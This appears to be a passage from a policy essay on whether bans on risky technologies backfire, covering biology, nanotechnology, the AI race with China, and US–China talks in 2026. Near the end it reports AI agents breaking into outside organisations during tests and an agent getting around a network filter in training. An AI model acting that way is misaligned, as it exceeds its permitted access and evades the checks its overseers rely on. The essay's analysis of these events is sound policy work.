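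In a 2026 safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a test in which biologists with doctoral-level training planned a dangerous project on paper. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though the graders did not consider any plan fully workable. OpenAI tested its model GPT-5 on a common laboratory procedure with the start-up Red Queen Bio. Over several rounds of experiments, the model's suggestions made the procedure 79 times as efficient. This was a company's own test of a single procedure, but it suggests that a skilled team can benefit greatly from a model that helps a beginner only a little.

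A state already has such teams. If AI helps them most, a ban on advanced AI would deprive a secret government programme of more help than the trial with beginners suggests, unless the government could train an equivalent model itself. The same applies to a trained biologist who decides to attack alone and could not train such a model.

### How permitted research helps violators

Researchers who obey a ban are often defenders, as the argument that bans backfire assumes, but they also accidentally help the people they are defending against. Critics of a ban have to count both effects.

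Some of that help comes through publication. In 2001 Australian scientists who were trying to control plagues of mice altered mousepox, a virus that does not make people ill. To their surprise, the new virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains that people feared someone could make smallpox resistant to vaccines in the same way. The Australian government still judged it safer to publish, because it worried that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be.

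A ban on weapons research would not have prevented this discovery, because the scientists were working on pest control. A broad ban on altering viruses would have prevented it, but would also have stopped a great deal of useful medicine. The case also weakens the claim that openness mainly helps defenders. Vaccine developers and potential attackers learned of the result at the same time, and only those with enough money and skill could use it. It was probably quite useful to any state with a secret programme, but Aum Shinrikyo could not have done much with it.

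Lawful research also makes dangerous work faster and cheaper. *Innovation's Darker Future* (Wittes, 2010) describes a team that announced in 2002 that it had built a poliovirus from pieces of DNA, which had taken three years. The following year, another team built a viral genome of similar length in two weeks. Wittes quotes the Princeton bioterrorism expert Christopher Chyba, who noted that costs were falling steeply and compared the change to computing's move from industrial machines to household goods. A secret group could not have lowered these costs by itself, but it benefits because thousands of laboratories want better tools and companies compete to sell them.

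Wittes instead concluded from this history that the knowledge and tools had already spread too widely for even the most repressive measures to recover, and that basic research and good public health were the best protection. He imagined a graduate student who secretly recreates smallpox in 2025 and starts an epidemic. No such attack has happened, so he may have underestimated the remaining difficulties. He was right that a ban cannot erase published knowledge, but it can still prevent new discoveries.

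Lawful laboratories can also supply dangerous material. Aum's members tried and failed to steal anthrax from one, and a sympathiser then appears to have given them access to the vaccine strain. *Dual-use decision making* recounts that letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in the United States and killed five in the autumn of 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory, but he died before he could be tried, and some people still dispute the finding. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in recent American history came from research that the Biological Weapons Convention allows. The case would also show that the distinction between a state and a small group is not always clear, because one employee may have a state's materials and training.

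In AI, companies sometimes release a finished model for anyone to download. Users can then retrain it to answer questions it was built to refuse, and the company cannot take it back. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best of these open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. In October 2025, using a broader index of abilities, it put the average gap at about three months. The methods differ and the gap has probably changed since then, but a group that cannot train a leading model can evidently get a fairly similar one before long. As long as companies keep releasing models, the group can keep getting better ones without doing any research.

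A halt to advanced training would stop this supply of better models but leave existing ones in circulation. A limit based on the size of data centres would miss some specialised biology models, which can need far less computing power than a leading chatbot. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked.

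### Who would gain from a ban

A violator can move ahead of everyone who obeys a ban and still be less dangerous than it would have been without one. In the invented example below, everyone's ability is measured by the year open research would have reached it. A ban on a whole field begins in year 0. Without the ban, a secret state programme stays level with open research, and a small group follows five years behind. With the ban, the state advances alone at half speed, while the small group catches up with the research already published and then stops, because it makes no discoveries itself.

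| Ability after 20 years | People who obey the law | Secret state programme | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a ban | Year 20 | Year 20 | Year 15 |
| With a ban | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 0 |

The ban puts the state ten years ahead of everyone who obeys it, and the small group, which was five years behind them, catches up with them. Kurzweil was right that violators would hold a larger share of the expertise. But the state would be ten years less advanced than it would have been without the ban, and the small group would be fifteen years less advanced. Their weapons would be worse, but so would the defences. Whether people would be safer depends on how much worse each would be. Supporters of a ban should worry most about the state being able to advance at full speed alone, because it would then lose no progress and lead by twenty years.

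How closely each technology fits this example depends on what violators can do without outside help:

| Technology | A state with its own laboratories | A small group |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Would gain a lead, though it would advance more slowly without foreign research | Would draw closer to law-abiding researchers but become less capable than without a ban |
| Nanotechnology | Could gain a very large lead, but only if self-copying machines are possible and it could invent them alone | Would gain almost nothing, since nobody has produced a design for it to copy |
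| AI | Would gain a lead if it had enough advanced chips and could hide them | Would keep the models already released but get no better ones, apart from small specialised models |

In genetics, a narrow ban changes these results considerably. If scientists give up only the experiments most useful to an attacker, they can keep improving vaccines and treatments, so a small group does not catch up with them. The group also loses access to published results it could never have produced itself. A state could still do the forbidden experiments in secret and learn something others did not know. That advantage would be limited to one kind of weapon, though it could be serious if the weapon were contagious.

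For nanotechnology, the main uncertainty is whether those who break a ban would have anything to gain. A state that secretly built the first self-copying machine would face rivals who had never studied one. But its scientists would have to solve alone a problem that open research has not solved in the 25 years since Joy's essay. A small group is extremely unlikely to do that.

Breaking a ban would give a state the most dangerous advantage in AI, because a leading model can help develop the next one, so a lead might grow quickly. States also depend most on others for AI. A government cut off from the few makers of advanced chips would have to make its own or smuggle them. The United States and China would be the hardest to constrain, since both already have many chips and strong research teams. If either broke an agreement to halt, it would lose the other's published research but could continue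 with what it had.

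## Does a technological lead protect democracies?

If a state could gain a dangerous lead in AI by secretly breaking a ban, democracies have a reason to keep the lead themselves. But a lead protects people only if the leading country can use its knowledge to stop an attack, which depends on how much harder it is to protect people than to harm them.

### Whether attack or defence is cheaper

Strategists call the relative cost of attacking and defending the offence–defence balance. If an attack costs $1 million and protecting everyone against it costs $100 million, the attacker has the advantage. A rich country can still afford to defend itself against a cult at that ratio, but not against a rival of similar wealth. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that arms races and wars are more likely when attackers have the advantage, because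 each country then gains by acting first.

Attackers have the advantage in engineered disease, and a lead in biology can shorten the wait for a vaccine but not remove it. In 2017 Canadian virologists announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that has probably died out, from DNA they had ordered by post for about $100,000. An attack would not cost the same, since the virologists were experts and horsepox is not thought to endanger people. But the American programme to develop and buy coronavirus vaccines cost more than $10 billion, and about 300,000 Americans had died before the first doses were ready.

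For self-replicating machines, the balance is theoretical. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, published in April, the same month as Joy's essay, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast such machines could consume the living world and how soon anyone would notice. He estimated that the smallest workable machine would contain about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. With no other limits, the descendants of one machine could use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours. Wind would take roughly a month to spread them around the world from a single site, but only 40 minutes if someone released them at a million sites.

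Self-replicating nanomachines that consumed the biosphere would release waste heat, which infrared satellites could detect. The faster the machines worked, the hotter they would run. Machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish, which Freitas considered plenty of time to respond. Still slower ones would need many years, and plants would regrow in the meantime.

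The warning would be much shorter with "gray dust", floating machines that build themselves from the air and run on sunlight. They would reach 1 per cent of the amount needed to block the sun after 1.85 days, and the full amount 3.5 hours later. The dust multiplies so quickly that, by Freitas's figures, instruments a million times as sensitive would lengthen the warning only from 3.5 hours to about 14. He proposed sending up tiny machines with nets from a million sites, but they would take a day to sweep the atmosphere once. He thought they could still catch up, because the dust would multiply much more slowly once it blocked its own sunlight.

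Freitas thought machines designed mainly to destroy living things would be harder to stop than machines designed to turn living things into more machines. These machines would first multiply as quietly as possible and then attack. While they multiplied, defenders would have several advantages. Defenders could build their own machines in advance, those machines would not need to copy themselves, and wrecking a complex machine would be easier than building one. Once the attack began, only building machines in advance would still be a full advantage.

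All this assumes that defenders have molecular machines as advanced as the attacker's. In their later book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Ralph Merkle concluded that trying to block nanotechnology would backfire, mainly by slowing responsible groups' work on defences. Yet in his earlier paper, Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves in the wild, though he would have allowed computer simulations and research on defences to continue. The two positions are compatible if engineers can learn to stop a replicator without building one. Nobody has tested his figures, which rest on designs that exist only on paper.

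AI-enabled cyberattacks are already happening. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called his country's lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. A simple calculation supports part of his claim. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its owner and an intruder search for them independently. The intruder can use any flaw he finds that the owner misses.

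| Share of flaws the owner finds | Share the intruder finds | Flaws the intruder can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 90% | 50% | 5 |
| 50% | 90% | 45 |

When an intruder and an owner have equally good tools, improvements to those tools help the intruder at first and the owner later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). A lead matters a great deal in the last two rows of the table, but only if the owner uses it to find and repair flaws. In a US government competition in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and correctly repaired 43.

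Software fixes also have to reach the computers that need them. In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. The program used a technique that the US National Security Agency had developed and failed to keep secret. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack, so by their account America's lead in cyberattack had helped an enemy harm one of America's allies.

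Attackers can also use the leader's products. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese government had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the hackers broke into only a few of their targets. A company's lead therefore protects people only if the company also controls who uses its model.

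### Defences that do not need dangerous research

How much a ban would weaken defences depends on what defenders need to study. Vaccines and drugs against a particular agent usually require research on that agent or its relatives. The designers of the leading coronavirus vaccines relied on earlier work on MERS, a related virus, from which they had learned how to hold one of its proteins in the shape that immune cells need to recognise. They had to understand the virus, but did not have to make it more dangerous. A vaccine against an altered virus is a harder case, because researchers may want to make the alteration themselves to test whether the vaccine still works.

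Other defences work against almost any airborne disease. N95 masks filter out at least 95 per cent of particles in tests with fine salt. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported that lamps producing short-wavelength ultraviolet light removed more than 98 per cent of a common skin bacterium from the air in a room-sized chamber. Health agencies can also look for new diseases by sequencing all the genetic material in sewage and watching for anything that is multiplying.

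Software companies have to look for flaws, but they can prevent many without studying attacks. Google began writing new parts of Android in programming languages that rule out common errors in handling memory. It reported that these errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024.

| Defence | What researchers need | Effect of a ban on creating more dangerous agents or systems | Effect of a ban on the whole field |
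|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and drugs for known diseases | The agent, a relative or its genetic sequence | Small | Severe |
| Vaccines for altered diseases | Sometimes the altered agent itself | Possibly large | Severe |
| Clean air and protective equipment | Engineering and harmless test particles | None | Almost none |
| Disease surveillance | Sequencing machines and samples | None | Large if the ban covers sequencing |
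| Software repair | Knowledge of flaws, and increasingly AI | Large if the ban covers tools that find flaws | Large, though older methods would remain |
| Machines that catch replicators | Advanced nanotechnology, but perhaps no replicator | Uncertain | Severe |

In the earlier calculation, d was the share of working weapons that defences stop. Suppose specific vaccines and drugs stop 60 per cent of biological weapons, and general measures, such as clean air, stop half of the rest, so that d is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. A ban that ended all work on vaccines and drugs and made the existing ones useless would lower d to 0.5, and two and a half times as many weapons would get through. A narrow ban that lowered the share stopped by vaccines and drugs only from 60 to 55 per cent would let through one-eighth more. Even after the broad ban, a government could bring d back to 0.8 by improving the general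 measures until they stopped 80 per cent of weapons.

Filters protect people indoors and masks protect their wearers, but these general measures would not save crops or wild animals from mirror bacteria, or help anyone who is already ill. A government that relied on them would still want medical research, though it could give up the most dangerous experiments without losing much.

### When precautions look like threats

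Research on a threat can also alarm other countries. In a security dilemma, one side's precautions look to another like preparations for attack, so the other side responds and both end up less safe. This can happen even if neither side wants war.

In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a replica of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Military intelligence officials also planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered, to check whether the American vaccine still worked. The American government said the work was all defensive, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows, but some arms control experts thought the bomblet broke the treaty. A foreign government that learned of these secret projects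 would have had good reason to worry, just as Soviet belief in a hidden American programme had helped to justify the Soviet programme.

Jervis thought the security dilemma was weakest when countries could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Defences that do not need dangerous research, such as air filters, therefore have the further advantage of not making other countries feel threatened. Most advanced AI lacks this advantage. For example, if a country has a system that finds software flaws, a rival cannot tell whether the country means to repair those flaws or use them to attack.

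### A model of the race

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how competition might affect safety when several teams want to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a skill level, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

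A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so a team does not care who wins when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's skill and the best is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). It will therefore not try to overtake as long as

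s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. With complete enmity and a lead of 0.3, it chooses safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is only 0.5, a leader with the same lead chooses safety of 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent.

A larger lead makes the leader safer, as supporters of the stay-ahead policy expect, but so does less enmity. A policy that increases both the lead and enmity may not make the leader any safer. If it widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375.

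The table below applies the paper's formulas to two and five teams. When μ is 1, a team that drops all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in skill. When μ is 4, it can make up for only a quarter of that difference.

| μ | Enmity | Teams | Risk if teams know nobody's skill | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
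| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. If every team's skill is known, a larger number makes it more likely that one is close behind the leader. The exception, shown in the last two rows, is when each team knows only its own skill. Then only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

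The teams are safest when they know nothing, because no team can tell whether it is weak or whether the race is close. This makes verification a problem, since inspectors would give rivals the kind of information that raises the risk in most rows of the table. But the table assumes that the teams have no agreement. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes trust harder to build, and that teams which trust one another could agree to take more precautions than they would in a race.

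*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model assumes a disaster is equally bad for every team. A company that expected others to suffer most of the harm would be less careful than these figures imply. The model also has just one round, so no team can learn from a small accident or steal or sabotage a rival's work.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result with a different model, in which countries race however large the possible disaster is. Suppose that either of two countries' systems would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a worldwide disaster, and only the first to finish matters. A country that drops out still faces the 10 per cent risk from its rival and gives up its chance at the prize, so even a larger disaster would give it no reason to drop out.

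Dropping out makes more sense if it persuades the rival to slow down too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of a race wrongly treat the rival's choice as fixed. If one country's racing makes the other more likely to race, it helps create the danger the first country wanted to escape, and may not be in that country's interest. Much therefore depends on whether China would slow down if the United States did, which neither model can show.

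### Leads in the nuclear age

Fear of a German atomic bomb led the United States to develop one. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and it returned the research to civilian control. The Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago managed in December 1942. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind Germany was. The United States tested its first bomb eight months later.

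The Americans couldn't have known in 1939 that Germany would give up, so it was reasonable to begin. Their haste after the Strasbourg papers is harder to explain as a response to a German race, though by then they also hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but almost all his colleagues stayed. In the race model, information is dangerous on average but helps a leader that discovers it is far ahead. The Americans did not slow down when they discovered that they were far ahead.

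The United States later raced to overcome a Soviet lead that did not exist. In late 1957 its intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign. By September 1961 satellite photographs had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was about four. The United States was well ahead, yet it went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. In 1962 the Soviet Union placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for its weakness.

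Past technological leads were short. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date for that test. The Soviet scientists had help from spies, especially Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb. During the monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, so the American bomb did not stop it from taking considerable risks.

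A weaker lead might have been worse. If Germany had made faster progress, an American decision not to start a bomb project could have lost the war. Stalin might also have gone further in Berlin if he had been the only leader with the bomb. Nobody can know what would have happened, but democracies had more reason to fear a Soviet monopoly than the Soviet Union had to fear the American one, since the Americans did not use their monopoly to attack it. This is the best historical argument for staying ahead, but it only supports preventing a dictatorship from being the sole holder of a decisive weapon, which does not require leading at every stage.

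Democracies fell far behind in biological weapons. From the early 1970s the Soviet Union had an enormous secret programme and the United States had none. As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union gained little from the programme, whose only known victims were Soviet citizens. America's nuclear weapons probably deterred a deliberate attack, so a country may not need to lead in a technology to deter another state from using it. But it could not count on nuclear weapons to protect it from a cult, or from an accident that spread from a Soviet laboratory.

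### The size of the American lead in AI

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 used votes from a website where people choose the better of two answers from unnamed models. On that measure, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Voters may not notice differences that matter in scientific or military work, so their votes probably understate the gap.

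The United States is further ahead in computing power. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the country had about 75 per cent of the capacity in the large AI computing clusters Epoch could identify, compared with China's 15 per cent. Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He belongs to the government that restricts those chips, so his estimate is not independent, but it fits the view that China has stayed close in models despite having much less hardware.

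It is hard to tell how far export controls have widened the gap. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it had trained on about 2,000 H800 chips, a type Nvidia designed to satisfy the first American rules. The model came close to the best American ones, and its final training run reportedly cost under $6 million. This suggests that the early controls did not prevent rapid progress. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years, and blamed a shortage of computing power.

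Without the controls, China might have caught up, but the steady gap makes it hard to argue that they have produced the large, growing lead some supporters hoped for. The controls may also have encouraged China to make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, because they were trying to develop alternatives.

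The Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the new measures increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips. Renting chips in a foreign data centre had let a company use them without importing them. If the restrictions work, their effect on Chinese models will take time to appear, because developers can still use the chips they already have.

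### Whether rivals would sabotage a large lead

A large lead might provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, argued that no major power would let another achieve lasting dominance through AI. Rivals would fear conquest if a leading AI project succeeded and disaster if its builders lost control. They would first spy on the project, then interfere with its training or power supply, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. The paper called the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

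If they are right, a government can use a modest lead for defence but would endanger itself by trying to turn it into supremacy. The threat is plausible because data centres are large, depend on outside electricity and are hard to protect completely. But it differs from nuclear deterrence because the rival has to attack before the other side has done anything to it. The rival also has to notice the decisive project in time and judge its progress correctly. A misjudgement like the missile gap could lead it to bomb a harmless data centre and start a war.

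Past sabotage has usually done little more than delay its target. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more money and people into secret nuclear work. The Stuxnet computer program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them and kept adding more. Someone who shares a design for AI across several hidden sites would be even harder to stop.

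Wang has since become chief AI officer at Meta and still warns about the technology. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes an essay he published on 22 November 2026, where he found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than themselves. Tegmark objected to the race because he feared the same loss of control.

### The laboratories' pauses in 2026

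The leading American companies had already lost control of some systems that summer, on a much smaller scale. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. At the end of the month, Anadolu Agency reported that three of Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured security tests.

OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training, and the company announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a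 release planned for October.

These pauses show that companies in a close race will sometimes stop. A two-week pause takes up about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead over China, though it may take up much more of one company's lead over its American competitors. But the companies stopped after their systems had broken into other organisations, and the leading company is often the first to encounter a new kind of failure. The lead gave them time to respond to the breaches but did not protect the organisations that their systems attacked.

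### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments had also begun to discuss the risks. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries had announced a dialogue in September and were to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of it, which differ mainly in that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The two countries would exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

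In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and hoped the talks would prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that competition would continue. Sharing testing methods is a modest step, but it could make both countries' systems safer without either learning how far ahead the other is.

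Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly after the new chip restrictions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the restrictions as a source of fresh friction. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi as wanting to keep AI "under human control". In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

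The new understanding is broader but vague. VOA noted that no written statement after the meeting mentioned it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how it would work or be monitored, and that they still had to decide what counts as a major military action.

American and Chinese military officials were also holding regular talks. In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported two meetings in November, one on communication in a crisis and the other on avoiding unsafe encounters between the two countries' forces. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said that the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China or change its government. But he also insisted on a "favorable balance of power"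 in the region. Chinese officials have to decide whether a country that restricts their access to chips and wants to stay stronger in their region is only protecting itself.
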